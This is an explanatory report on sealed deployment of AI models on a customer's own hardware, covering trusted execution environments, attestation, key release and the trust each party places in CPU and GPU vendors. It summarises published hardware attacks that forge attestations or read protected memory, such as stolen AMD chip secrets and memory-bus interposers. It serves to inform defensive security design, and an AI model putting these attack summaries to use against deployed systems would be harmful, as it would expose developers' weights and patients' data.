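# Who must trust whom when an AI model runs sealed on the recipient's own hardware

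## What is sealed deployment, and who are the three parties?

Sealed deployment means running an AI model on a customer's own hardware so that the customer can use the model but cannot read it. The developer, which owns the model, encrypts its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine the model's answers) before shipping them. The recipient, which is the customer, houses and operates the machine and supplies the data. The machine's processors decrypt the weights only inside a region of memory that the recipient's own administrators should be unable to read. Both sides depend on a third party, the hardware vendor, which makes the processors and whose keys and firmware support the claim that this region cannot be read from outside.

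A hospital might want a language model to read patient records and draft discharge letters. It has a GPU server on site and does not want the records to leave the building. The developer of the model it prefers has spent heavily on training and does not want copies of the weights to circulate.

Neither of the usual arrangements protects both the hospital and the developer. With a remote API, the hospital sends each record to the developer's servers and gets an answer back. The weights stay with the developer, but its servers handle every record in plain text. With open weights, the hospital downloads the model file and runs it itself. No record leaves the building, but the developer permanently loses control of the file, because the hospital, or a thief who breaks into its network, can copy it, retrain it or pass it on. NVIDIA, the GPU maker, compares the options in a small table, which lists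 an API as protecting the provider's intellectual property and open weights as protecting the customer's data. It lists confidential computing, the technology behind sealed deployment, as protecting both, though here NVIDIA is describing its own product.

A model computes its answer by multiplying inputs and weights together, and the chip needs both in unencrypted form to do that. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating on data that stay encrypted, would remove that need. In *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), however, the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. So the weights and the patient records have to be in readable form in the same place, and whether they stay secret depends on who can see into it.

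### The building blocks

Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, a language model developer, explains that a running program still keeps its data unencrypted in memory, where the operating system and anyone with administrator rights can read it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this in hardware. The processor encrypts the protected region of memory with keys that it generates internally and never exposes to software, so an administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext. The processor also disables the debugging tools that an outsider could use to pause the program or trace its steps.

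A TEE can hold a single program or a whole virtual machine, which is a complete computer created in software and run on a physical one. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine; Intel sells the technology as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. The hospital's server boots an ordinary operating system, the host, which starts the confidential virtual machine but cannot see inside it. The software inside it comes from the guest image, a file that contains an operating system, drivers and the inference runtime. The runtime is the program that loads the weights and computes answers. The runtime should be considered separately from the weights because one runtime can serve many models, and a flaw in it can expose patient data whichever model is loaded.

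Language models run on GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory. Protecting only the CPU would leave the weights exposed on their way to the GPU and in its memory. GPU confidential computing extends the protection to the GPU, usually as two TEEs with an encrypted link between them. Software in the virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the GPU and sends them over, and the GPU decrypts them in its own protected memory. NVIDIA supports this on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. Outsiders have limited knowledge of the mechanism. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece its account together from scattered sources because public specifications were lacking.

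Closed memory is of little use if the wrong program is running in it. A measurement identifies the program. It is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the TEE, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, of those measurements and of the configuration in which the software runs. The chip signs with a private attestation key, and the hardware vendor certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip. NVIDIA fuses this key into the silicon of its current GPUs at manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host, as its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes. An attestation identifies the software but does not show what the software does with a patient record.

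The key broker is a service that checks an attestation against a policy and, if the attestation passes, releases the key that decrypts the model's weights.

### One launch at the hospital

NVIDIA's blueprint for this arrangement, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines* (June 2026 version), has a chapter called *Reference Implementations* that describes a server the hospital could install. It is a Dell PowerEdge XE7745 with two 64-core AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, with about 760 GiB of GPU memory in total. At one byte per weight, that holds roughly 800 billion weights, with no room left for working memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at up to a few trillion weights, so the hospital could run a large sealed model on this server but not the largest ones. Fortanix, a data-security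 company, supplies the service that checks attestations and the one that holds the keys.

The launch itself follows NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, with some details from the blueprint's other chapters and from Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

1. The developer builds and signs the guest image, encrypts the weights and writes a release policy, which lists the measurements, firmware and hardware states it will accept. It lodges the key and the policy with the key broker. The image holds the inference runtime, a small attestation program, start-up scripts, GPU libraries, certificates and health checks, and by the design in NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* nothing else; the developer disables remote login. The encrypted weights can travel inside the image, sit on encrypted storage or arrive by download after the machine has started.

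2. The hospital's IT staff prepare the server. They set up the firmware and the host operating system, switch the GPUs into confidential mode and assign them to the virtual machine. The host does not even have an NVIDIA driver, because only the guest talks to the GPUs.

3. The staff start the confidential virtual machine from the developer's image. From now on they can switch it off or cut its network connection, but they cannot log in.

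4. The verifier, the service that examines evidence, sends the virtual machine a nonce, a fresh random number. The attestation program inside collects evidence from the CPU, evidence from the GPUs and the measurements of the guest software, all bound to that number. Without the nonce, somebody could record a good response from an honest machine and replay it later from a doctored one.

5. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values. It rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware, unexpected guest software, a disabled security feature, a revoked certificate or a GPU in an unapproved state. Fortanix does this job in NVIDIA's worked example, but it has competitors: Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the confidential virtual machine and the NVIDIA GPUs in one procedure, on-premises hardware included.

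6. The key broker confirms who is asking and what the verifier concluded, then releases the key over a secure channel. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, the protected environment puts a temporary public key into its signed attestation and the broker encrypts its reply to that key. The hospital's network carries the message without anyone there being able to open it.

7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them over the encrypted link to the GPUs.

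8. The inference runtime begins to accept requests. A doctor asks for a summary of a patient's record, the hospital's own application checks that the doctor may see it and forwards the request, and the answer comes back the same way.

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual queries. It reports that its GPUs reach up to 98% of their unprotected performance in confidential mode. That is a vendor's best-case figure, and NVIDIA says workloads lose more performance if they involve many small operations or heavy transfers between CPU and GPU.

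Sealed deployment also creates ongoing administrative work. Any change to the guest's kernel, drivers, runtime or security-relevant settings alters the measurements, and the broker then withholds the production key until someone has recorded and approved the new values. A hospital that normally patches its own servers on its own schedule would have to wait for the developer to patch this one.

### What each party wants

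Pattern Labs and Anthropic use a slightly different set of three parties from the one above: a model owner, a data owner and a service provider, which is the cloud company or on-premises operator that runs the machines. The model owner wants to keep the weights and the architecture (the layout of the model's calculations) secret without trusting the other two. The data owner wants the same for the model's inputs and outputs. The service provider wants to host the service while assuring both of them that it cannot access the weights or the data.

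The paper treats the first two requirements differently in one respect. Each owner would like to confirm that the software handling its secret is the software it agreed to, and to audit where the secret goes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list these checks as a requirement for the model owner but as optional for the data owner, while noting that a data owner who goes without these checks must explicitly trust the model owner. A hospital might reasonably object to this difference, since the developer normally supplies the software.

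Whoever runs the machines also takes a risk. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a March 2026 post, describes a "three-way trust dilemma" in which the infrastructure provider cannot know that a guest's workload is benign. The workload might carry malicious code or try to break out into the host. The hospital is in this position because it is being asked to run, next to its other systems, a sealed system that its security staff cannot log into.

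### When the recipient owns the building

In a public cloud, the three parties can be three separate organisations. The cloud company physically controls the machine, but it has commercial reasons to leave its customers' secrets alone and may also promise to do so. Amazon, for example, designed its Nitro system to shut out its own operators, wrote that guarantee into its service terms and had an outside firm verify the design, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic report.

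When the model runs on the hospital's premises, the hospital is two of the three parties, since it owns the data and runs the machine. The developer wants to hide the weights from the hospital.

Merging the roles of data owner and service provider mostly helps patient privacy, because the hospital no longer has to worry about a separate service provider reading its data. It also matters less where the network encryption ends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a service provider decrypts requests before forwarding them to the TEE, the data owner has shared its data with that provider, but here the hospital fills both roles. The remaining privacy risk is the developer's software inside the TEE.

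A developer who distrusts the hospital cannot rely on the hospital's assurance that it cannot read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also make the service provider responsible for guaranteeing that nobody has compromised the root of trust, the hardware and keys that attestations depend on. A hospital cannot guarantee that about a chip it did not make, so the guarantee has to come from the hardware vendor. This makes the vendor one of the three main parties here, though it has only a minor role in the cloud version.

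The vendor's guarantee also has limits that matter most in this setting. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like) from what the design protects against. In a cloud data centre, the provider's locks and guards cover some of that gap for the developer, but at the hospital the recipient controls physical access to the hardware.

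Although a hospital is unlikely to steal the model, a developer that sells sealed models will have other customers it knows less about, and an intruder who takes over the hospital's administrator accounts gains most of the hospital's powers over the machine. The standard threat model for confidential computing assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE.

### The roles behind the three parties

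In practice, "recipient" and "developer" each cover several jobs. NVIDIA's threat model divides the work among seven roles and lists what the others trust each role to do and what they withhold from it. The table below condenses that list and assigns each role to someone in the hospital example.

| Role in NVIDIA's design | At the hospital | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The developer | Defining the approved software, protecting the weights | The hospital's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
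| Enterprise data owner | The hospital's management | Deciding which data may enter and what anyone may log or keep | Readable weights, model keys, model internals |
| Platform operator | The hospital's IT department, or a contractor | Availability, a correct launch | Readable weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Confidential-computing software provider | Firms such as Fortanix | A correct implementation, verifiable measurements, patches | Production model keys, unless it also runs the key service |
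| Application developer | The hospital's programmers, or a supplier | The application's behaviour, access rights, logging | Readable weights, model keys |
| Key-release authority | The developer, or a firm it appoints | Enforcing the release policy, keeping an audit trail | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |
| End user | The doctor | Supplying authorised inputs | Model internals, administrative control |

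The hospital fills at least three of these roles and perhaps four, and it may contract some of them out. If an outside firm runs the server, the hospital is much like a cloud customer, because it wants to hide its data from the operator. The AI developer can also take on some of the roles. NVIDIA now offers a variant called Confidential Bare-Metal, in which the developer operates and verifies dedicated machines on the customer's premises.

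Whoever administers the key-release authority can decide which software gets the key, so NVIDIA's threat model lists a compromised key-release administrator as a threat the design does not protect against. In the blueprint's launch sequence, the key service is on the customer's site, but the developer controls the policy for the model key. In a companion design for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers, the developer runs the verifier and the key-release service or appoints someone to do so, according to NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*.

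Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run such a service. The first is the developer's account with a cloud company, which is convenient, but an attacker who steals the administrator's login can rewrite the policy and decrypt the weights. The second is a machine the developer owns, which avoids this risk, but the developer must then build its own secure key service, a hard engineering job. The third is inside the TEE, so that the key never exists outside it. They read *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND, as effectively requiring the third option for models that need either of its two highest security levels.

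The protection in the first row of the table is also weaker than it seems. The developer gets no access to the hospital's stored data, but it builds the guest image that the patient records pass through, and NVIDIA says the design does not protect against a malicious guest image. That is hard to reconcile with the blueprint's conclusion, where NVIDIA describes the data as "never exposed to anyone but the data owner".

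None of the seven rows in NVIDIA's table covers the chip maker, although the verifier relies on the chip maker's attestation keys at every launch. NVIDIA divides trust among the people who use the hardware and takes the hardware itself as given.

### Who offers sealed models in late 2026

Vendors have announced much more than they have documented in use. In the most prominent offer, Google put its Gemini models into preview in April 2026 on Google Distributed Cloud, its product for running Google services on customers' sites, with NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) reports that confidential computing keeps prompts and fine-tuning data encrypted and hidden from unauthorised parties, including the infrastructure's operators. Google presumably wants the same protection for Gemini's weights, but the report does not state this. The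 New Indian Express' *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (2026) reports that in July Google told Indian companies they could run Gemini entirely within their own infrastructure, with supporting services that need no connection to the public internet. The article names no customer that has done so.

The other main route is through Dell, which announced in May that Gemini would run on its PowerEdge servers through Google Distributed Cloud, and that it was working with SpaceXAI to bring the Grok models to customers' sites (Computer Weekly, *As AI costs spiral, Dell pitches return to on-premise datacentres*). The Grok project is the clearer case of sealing. NVIDIA lists it among its customer and partner success stories and says it is meant to protect both proprietary weights and enterprise data on Blackwell GPUs. The same list includes Deepgram,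 a speech-recognition company that uses Fortanix's software to keep its weights and its customers' audio encrypted in regulated on-premises environments. Fortanix (2025) had announced a ready-made on-premises platform with NVIDIA the previous October. These accounts all come from sellers, and none identifies a hospital or any other recipient that runs a sealed model in daily work.

The same announcements mention other companies without showing that they offer sealed deployment. Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted uses the same building blocks, but its primer describes shutting out a cloud operator and does not present the product as being for customers' own hardware. Dell's October 2026 release includes software from the French developer Mistral and a model from Reflection. Dell has validated both for on-premises use, but that only establishes compatibility, and Reflection's model has open weights,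 so there is nothing to seal. Dell's May release names OpenAI as a partner in new on-premises products, which does not establish that OpenAI's own weights would leave its servers. Anthropic helped write the 2025 paper that names on-premises deployment as a use for confidential models, but that paper sets out design principles and is not evidence of a product.

Even with a willing developer, the hospital's engineers would have to put some of the system together themselves. NVIDIA's blueprint lists gaps that remain before production use. A cautious IT department might choose Ubuntu 24.04, a long-term-support Linux release, for the host, but its standard packages lack full support for launching confidential virtual machines on AMD or Intel processors. Ubuntu added standard support for AMD's version in 25.04 and for Intel's in 25.10.

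## What does the developer take on trust from the hardware vendor?

The developer may never see the hospital's server. What it knows about the machine comes from the attestation, and on that evidence the key broker decides whether to hand over the key to the weights. The broker's checks reduce to five conditions, joined by "and":

release the key only if C and S and M and V and N

A single failed condition is enough for the broker to refuse.

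| Condition | What the developer can settle itself | What it takes from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| C: the certificate chain ends at the vendor's root key | That each certificate carries a valid signature from the one above it | That the vendor certifies only keys that sit inside genuine chips |
| S: the signature on the attestation verifies | The arithmetic | That nobody outside the chip holds the private key |
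| M: the measurement is on the approved list | Which guest images are on the list | That the hash describes what the chip loaded, and the correct values for the vendor's own firmware |
| V: the firmware version is recent enough | The minimum version it demands | What each version fixes, and that the chip runs the version it reports |
| N: the attestation answers a fresh challenge | The random number, which the verifier picks | Nothing beyond the signature |

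C and V depend entirely on the vendor. The developer can follow a certificate chain up to AMD's or NVIDIA's root, but it cannot check the root itself. It can also demand version 21 of some firmware, but it cannot find out what that version does. S is a calculation that anyone can repeat, though its value depends on a secret that the vendor put into the chip. M depends on both the vendor and the developer, since the developer writes the list for its own guest image.

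Someone who holds a chip's attestation key can meet all five conditions. The measurement, the version and the random number are entries in one document under one signature, so the key holder can fill in whatever values the broker requires and sign them. The key already has a genuine certificate.

Some failures of the rule are the developer's own fault. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a broker that validates signatures incorrectly could accept a malicious image. They also warn that if the developer retires a guest image because of a security hole but leaves it on the approved list, an attacker can start the old image, break into it and obtain the key.

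A fresh answer shows that a genuine chip responded just now, but that chip may not be at the other end of the connection. SC Magazine UK reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from relaying a legitimate machine's evidence while the client encrypted its data to a malicious machine. The flaw affected Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp, among others. Those cases involve clients connecting to a server. A broker that encrypts the weights key to a public key inside the signed attestation may be less vulnerable, but its designers would have to show that.

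### How the vendors tie a key to a chip

AMD gives each processor a secret of its own, held in fuses, which are microscopic switches that can be set only once. A small security processor on the same chip starts before the main cores and derives the attestation key from this root secret and from the version of the firmware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe the derivation. It uses a hash function, H, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Versions run from 0 to 255, and the secret for version v is:

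s(v) = the root secret after 255 − v rounds of H

Firmware at version 20 receives the root secret hashed 235 times, and firmware at version 21 receives it hashed 234 times. Hashing version 21's secret once more produces version 20's, but nobody can compute version 21's secret from version 20's. The chip gives the firmware only the hashed value and blocks access to the root secret. On EPYC Milan, AMD's first server generation with SEV-SNP, the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode each have their own version number, and the derivation goes through them in turn. AMD's Key Distribution Service then supplies a certificate for that chip at that combination of versions.

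The hashing addresses a weakness in AMD's earlier designs. Those chips signed attestations with one fixed key, and the firmware version was just a field in the attestation. An attacker could install old firmware with a known hole, use the hole to steal the key, and sign attestations that claimed the newest version. Stealing a version-bound key should help an attacker much less. A hospital server on version 20 cannot produce the signature for version 21, even if an intruder fully controls its security processor, so a verifier that requires version 21 can tell patched machines from unpatched ones.

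Intel uses two keys. The processor derives the first, the provisioning certification key, from its internal secrets and its security version, and Intel issues the certificate for it. This key certifies the second, the attestation key, which a small Intel program called the quoting enclave creates on the machine and uses to sign attestations (which Intel calls "quotes"). Intel also publishes signed data showing verifiers which security versions it considers up to date.

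NVIDIA mentions only the signing key fused into each GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025 as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*), a study from IBM Research and Ohio State University, describes two levels of key. The fused key is the GPU's identity key. At start-up, the GPU derives the second key, the attestation key, from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and the identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. The chain then runs through three more certificates to NVIDIA's root. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate instead of the one the driver supplies, because a compromised driver could substitute a false one.

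A GPU attestation holds 64 records, each with the hash of one component or setting. The verifier compares these with reference manifests from NVIDIA, which list the acceptable values for the driver and the GPU's firmware, and queries another NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate has been revoked. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service can do the whole check, including the CPU's measurements. A developer that uses Fortanix or its own verifier instead still depends on NVIDIA for the certificates, revocation status and reference values. It cannot recompute the firmware's values from source code, because most of that code is closed.

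### Flaws in the design

Four things can go wrong on the vendor's side. The design can have a flaw, a signing key can leak, somebody can plant malicious code in the vendor's supply chain, or the vendor can sign something false. What the developer would notice differs in each case.

Design flaws are the best documented. In November 2026 a team from ETH Zurich and Google published SKYFALL, an attack on AMD processors that requires control of the hypervisor, the host software that starts and schedules virtual machines. The hospital's IT staff control the hypervisor as part of their normal work, so they could carry out the attack without opening the server. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team recovered a disk-encryption key and saved register values (the values a processor is working on) from a confidential virtual machine.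 To make the test easier, the team changed the virtual machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. The team says a real attacker could instead step the machine forward to that moment.

The attack exploits a shortcut that AMD processors use to predict where data lies in the cache. According to *SKYFALL*, the team's own summary, it also exploits gaps in AMD's earlier fixes for a related family of flaws. It reaches decrypted microcode patches and the protected memory of the server's management mode as well.

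The disk key is the worrying part for the developer, because the key to the weights must pass through the same processor when the virtual machine decrypts them and is presumably exposed in the same way. All five conditions of the broker's rule are truly met during such an attack, since the chip is genuine, the image is the approved one and nobody has forged anything.

The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes another case in which the attestation is accurate but insufficient. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center showed that a malicious host could disturb the stack pointer, which helps a program keep track of where it is, and so run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine. Attestation measures the software at launch, so it cannot detect that the approved software has since started to do something else. AMD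 rated the flaw as medium severity and had released microcode updates for its main server processors in July and October 2025, before the disclosure in January. One of the researchers also advised operators to consider switching off hyperthreading, a feature that lets two tasks share a processor core, on especially sensitive machines. That advice is sensible in a public cloud, but in sealed deployment the developer wants to keep the operator out, so it helps only if the broker can check the setting.

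Other flaws make the attestation itself false. Mior, published by a different ETH Zurich team, corrupts the table in which an AMD processor records who owns each page of memory. This let the team read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the team copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, and a genuine AMD chip then signed attestations that described the harmless image. Conditions C, S, V and N all hold here, but M fails and the broker can't detect it. The attack requires control of the hypervisor, the BIOS and a device such as a graphics card, all of which the hospital has. The team tested one current-generation chip, an EPYC 9135, and thinks the two previous generations may also be affected.

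Mior was the third attack in about a year to corrupt this table during start-up, after RMPocalypse in October 2025 and Fabricked in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked also needed only software, succeeded every time and could forge attestations. Mior is a separate flaw, unrelated to the fix for Fabricked. A developer should probably expect more such attacks. Switching to Intel would not end the problem, since Gu and colleagues also list published attacks on Intel TDX.

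The developer cannot detect a design flaw from the evidence its broker receives, so unless it looks for flaws itself, it learns of them when researchers or the vendor publish them. For models at RAND's top security level, Pattern Labs and Anthropic repeat RAND's recommendation that the owner employ experts to look for unknown vulnerabilities in such components, though few developers could do this for a processor.

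Once the vendor has a fix, the version condition becomes useful because the broker can refuse machines that lack the fix. But AMD's fixes take time to reach the hospital. AMD lists microcode for SKYFALL and firmware for Mior, both dated August 12, 2026, yet it planned to give server makers the complete platform firmware only in November for SKYFALL and December for Mior. The hospital would then have to wait for its server maker to release a BIOS update. If the developer raises its minimum version on the day of disclosure, the hospital may be unable to produce discharge letters after its next restart, but waiting means releasing keys to machines the developer knows are vulnerable.

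### The key that leaked from EPYC Milan

A leaked attestation key is worse than most design flaws because the thief no longer needs the protected environment. With the key, a program on an ordinary computer can answer the broker's challenge, sign a valid attestation and receive the key to the weights. The press article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that attackers extracted Intel's attestation key using probes on the memory bus. On EPYC Milan, attackers needed only software to steal the attestation key.

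Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, worked on EPYC 7413 processors. They assumed that the attacker has administrator rights on the host and can rewrite the server's firmware memory, for instance through the remote-management controller that most servers have. A hospital's administrators have that access, and so does anyone who steals their accounts.

Shen and Qin's attack has two stages, and AMD's version-bound keys withstood the first. In that stage, they ran their own code on the security processor using old firmware and a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021. AMD cannot remove the flaw from existing chips because it lies in boot code fixed at manufacture, but in 2021 it raised the version number of the repaired firmware. As intended, anyone who exploited the old firmware got only the secret for the lowest version and could not compute the secrets for later versions.

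The second stage targets the fuses that hold the root secret. AMD had blocked the firmware from reading these fuses but not from writing to them, and Shen and Qin found two independent ways to use that omission to recover the secret. An attacker who has the secret can compute the attestation key for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not yet released. Condition V therefore gives no protection on that chip, because the attacker can sign for whatever minimum version the developer sets. The broker cannot distinguish a patched Milan machine from an unpatched one whose secret has been recovered.

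Shen and Qin quote AMD as saying that no action was necessary, because an attacker must first carry out the earlier stage, which relies on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed. The researchers confirmed this dependency. But AMD introduced version-bound keys so that a vulnerability in old firmware would not endanger attestations for new firmware. If the keys fail whenever somebody exploits old firmware, they don't provide the protection that distinguishes them from the fixed keys they replaced. AMD's position would be stronger if a firmware update could prevent the first stage, but on Milan it can't.

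Shen and Qin tested only Milan. The two later generations, Zen 4 and Zen 5, have an additional check that blocks the first stage, but it is not known whether their fuses have the same weakness. The root secret is also unique to each chip, so stealing it from one server does not let anyone impersonate another. This is valuable in a public cloud, where a broker could accept only the chips it has on record, and an outsider with a secret stolen from some other machine would get nothing. But in sealed deployment the hospital's own chip is on record, so a dishonest recipient needs only that chip's secret.

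The developer could not distinguish the forged attestation from a real one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the key service log every decryption of the weights and, for particularly risky models, stay offline except when somebody needs it. A log might show more key releases than launches, but one extra request after a power cut or maintenance window would look like a hospital restarting its server. The dependable remedy for Milan is to refuse that processor generation altogether, which a developer can write into its policy.

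A stolen certificate-signing key would do far more damage than a stolen chip secret, because the thief could certify chips that do not exist. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list compromised attestation certificates among the inherent risks of confidential computing. The developer might notice a chip it had never registered, but otherwise it would depend on the vendor to discover the theft and revoke the certificates. Revocation would also lock out honest customers until they had new certificates.

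### Code planted at the vendor

The vendor could also be the victim of an attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who alters code in the vendor's source control or tampers with hardware before it reaches the data centre. These are scenarios in a threat model, and their paper does not report that either has happened to a maker of confidential hardware.

Attestation offers some protection against tampering after the vendor has signed the firmware. A server whose firmware was altered in transit should fail, because the altered firmware either lacks a valid signature or produces a hash that is not in the vendor's manifest. But attestation can't detect malicious code that an attacker adds to the source before the vendor compiles it. The vendor would sign the resulting firmware and publish its hash as the correct value, so the broker would find a match. Each supplier also adds to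 what the developer must trust. On some NVIDIA systems, the chain of start-up checks begins with a controller made by Microchip, so a developer that trusts NVIDIA is also trusting a part that NVIDIA buys in.

Outsiders can find planted code or honest mistakes only in the parts of a product they can examine. AMD let Google audit its security processor's firmware before SEV-SNP's release, and the audit found multiple vulnerabilities. In 2023 AMD published part of that firmware, and another researcher then found typing errors and missing checks on input. NVIDIA has open-sourced its kernel drivers and some attestation tools, but the GPU's firmware and much of CUDA, its computing platform, remain closed.

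Gu and colleagues tried to establish what they could about NVIDIA's system. They instrumented the open drivers, intercepted calls to the closed libraries and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. They tested only one of the eight H100 GPUs in their AMD server because their platform did not support several GPUs in confidential mode.

The team could confirm that confidential mode closes off most of the GPU from the host. They read every position in the 16-megabyte region through which the host normally controls the GPU, making more than four million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the positions returned values. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero and 1,042 positions still returned a value. The team could not say what most of these are for, because NVIDIA does not document them.

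They also traced six routes that data take between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU. Control commands have encrypted contents but readable headers, and a hostile host might reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the headers. Large memory transfers reveal some information about their size through the time they take. The signals confirming that the GPU has wiped its memory are unprotected, so a host could tamper with them. None of these weaknesses exposed weights or patient data, and the team reported all of them to NVIDIA.

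The sixth route, CUDA's own, carries the model weights and the user's data. Gu and colleagues recorded both its confidentiality and its integrity as unknown. The relevant software is closed, and they call their account of how it must protect the data "reasoned speculation". This is the study's most important gap for the developer, because nobody outside NVIDIA could check the route that matters most to it. The study also leaves open how far its findings apply to newer hardware. The hospital's eight GPUs belong to the Blackwell generation, and the driver code suggests that NVIDIA has since moved some start-up duties to a different part of the chip.

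The developer needs both the CPU vendor's and the GPU vendor's products to be secure, because a secure GPU would not make up for a weak CPU. The virtual machine on the CPU holds the weights before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that whoever compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

### A vendor that signs something false

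The vendor could also deceive the developer deliberately. It could certify a key that exists outside any chip, or publish a reference value for firmware that copies out the weights. It might do so for commercial reasons, because of a dishonest employee, or under pressure from a state. All five conditions would still hold, because each ultimately relies on statements the vendor is entitled to make. The developer's broker could check those statements only against evidence from a second vendor. Routine checks would not expose the deception, though a leak or successful reverse engineering might.

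A vendor that made a false statement would risk its whole confidential-computing business. That risk is a real deterrent, but it is weaker when the statement is aimed at one customer, because few people would see it.

A vendor can also mislead without lying, by being slow to declare its products unsafe. In 2022, researchers published ÆPIC Leak and SGX.Fail, two sets of findings about Intel's older SGX technology. Vulnerable machines kept a "TRUSTED" attestation status for months afterwards, according to a history of the field on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. The vendor has to weigh the need for a warning against the disruption to customers whose systems would stop working. The developer can at least protect itself against such delays by ignoring the vendor's overall verdict and setting its own stricter minimum for the version numbers in the attestation, provided the hospital will accept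 the interruptions.

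## Can the weights stay secret from a recipient who owns the machine?

Someone who owns a server can open it and reach the memory modules, which plug into slots beside the processor. Everything the processor stores in them crosses exposed contacts on the circuit board. An attacker can record or alter this traffic with an interposer, a small board that sits between a module and its slot. Between September 2025 and September 2026, academic teams published four such attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop. Their results suggest that a determined recipient with current Intel or AMD hardware could obtain sealed weights.

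According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail needs control of the operating system's kernel as well as access to the hardware. In a public cloud, different people often hold these two kinds of access. A technician with a key to the server racks may have no administrator login, and an intruder with a stolen login may have no way to reach the hardware. The hospital has both kinds of access, and it can take a server offline for a weekend and work on it without the developer watching. It can also buy a second server with the same processor to practise on, even if that ruins the machine.

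The hospital's management doesn't have to be involved in the attack. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists other people who could fit an interposer: technicians and contractors with access to the racks, someone who tampers with a server in transit, and law enforcement with the power to compel access. At the hospital, one dishonest member of the IT department might have everything the attack requires.

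### Two protections that server memory lacks

A TEE encrypts its memory, so an interposer sees only ciphertext. But today's servers encrypt memory deterministically. The ciphertext depends on three things:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If the processor writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears twice. An observer cannot read the ciphertext directly but can gradually build a dictionary that matches repeated ciphertexts to known values. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, calls this repetition a major cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

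Intel's first version of SGX, its older technology for protecting single programs, did not have this weakness. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) describes schemes of that type, which give each 64-byte block of memory a version number that changes with every write:

ciphertext = data ⊕ E(key, address, version)

The symbol ⊕ means combining the two bit by bit. The version number differs each time, so the same data encrypts to a different ciphertext at every write, which makes the dictionary useless.

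Server memory also lacks freshness, the assurance that the processor reads back the latest data it wrote. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory without freshness to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone blocks a new line from being written, the old one remains and still makes sense to the person with the key. An attacker who can restore old contents can therefore change what a protected program does without breaking the encryption.

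A check value stored beside each block exposes crude tampering, but it doesn't prove that the block is fresh. An attacker can put back an old block with its old version number and check value, and the three will match. The early SGX design prevented this with a tree of version numbers. Each level protects the one below it, and the top level stays inside the processor, where an interposer can't reach it. Every access to protected memory may then require several more to check the version numbers up the tree.

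*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), Intel's own paper, first published in 2021, explains why the company gave this up for servers. In Intel's design, each additional level of the tree multiplies the memory it can protect by eight. The move to servers raised the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, a factor of about 2,000, which would have required four more levels. The version numbers also take up memory. At 64 bits for each 64-byte block, they occupy an eighth as much memory as they protect, or 128 gigabytes for a terabyte. Intel removed the tree, leaving only a small delay on each memory operation for the encryption. *SecScale* (2024), an academic proposal for a server TEE, similarly describes the newer SGX as much faster and able to cover far more memory, but without a key security guarantee.

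Intel disclosed the limits of the server design. Johnson and colleagues include a table of protections in which the design offers neither integrity nor replay protection against hardware attacks. It does offer confidentiality, but a footnote limits this to attackers who see the ciphertext only once and not while the system is changing the data. That protects against a thief who steals a memory module, but not against a hospital that runs the server every day and sees the ciphertext change all the time.

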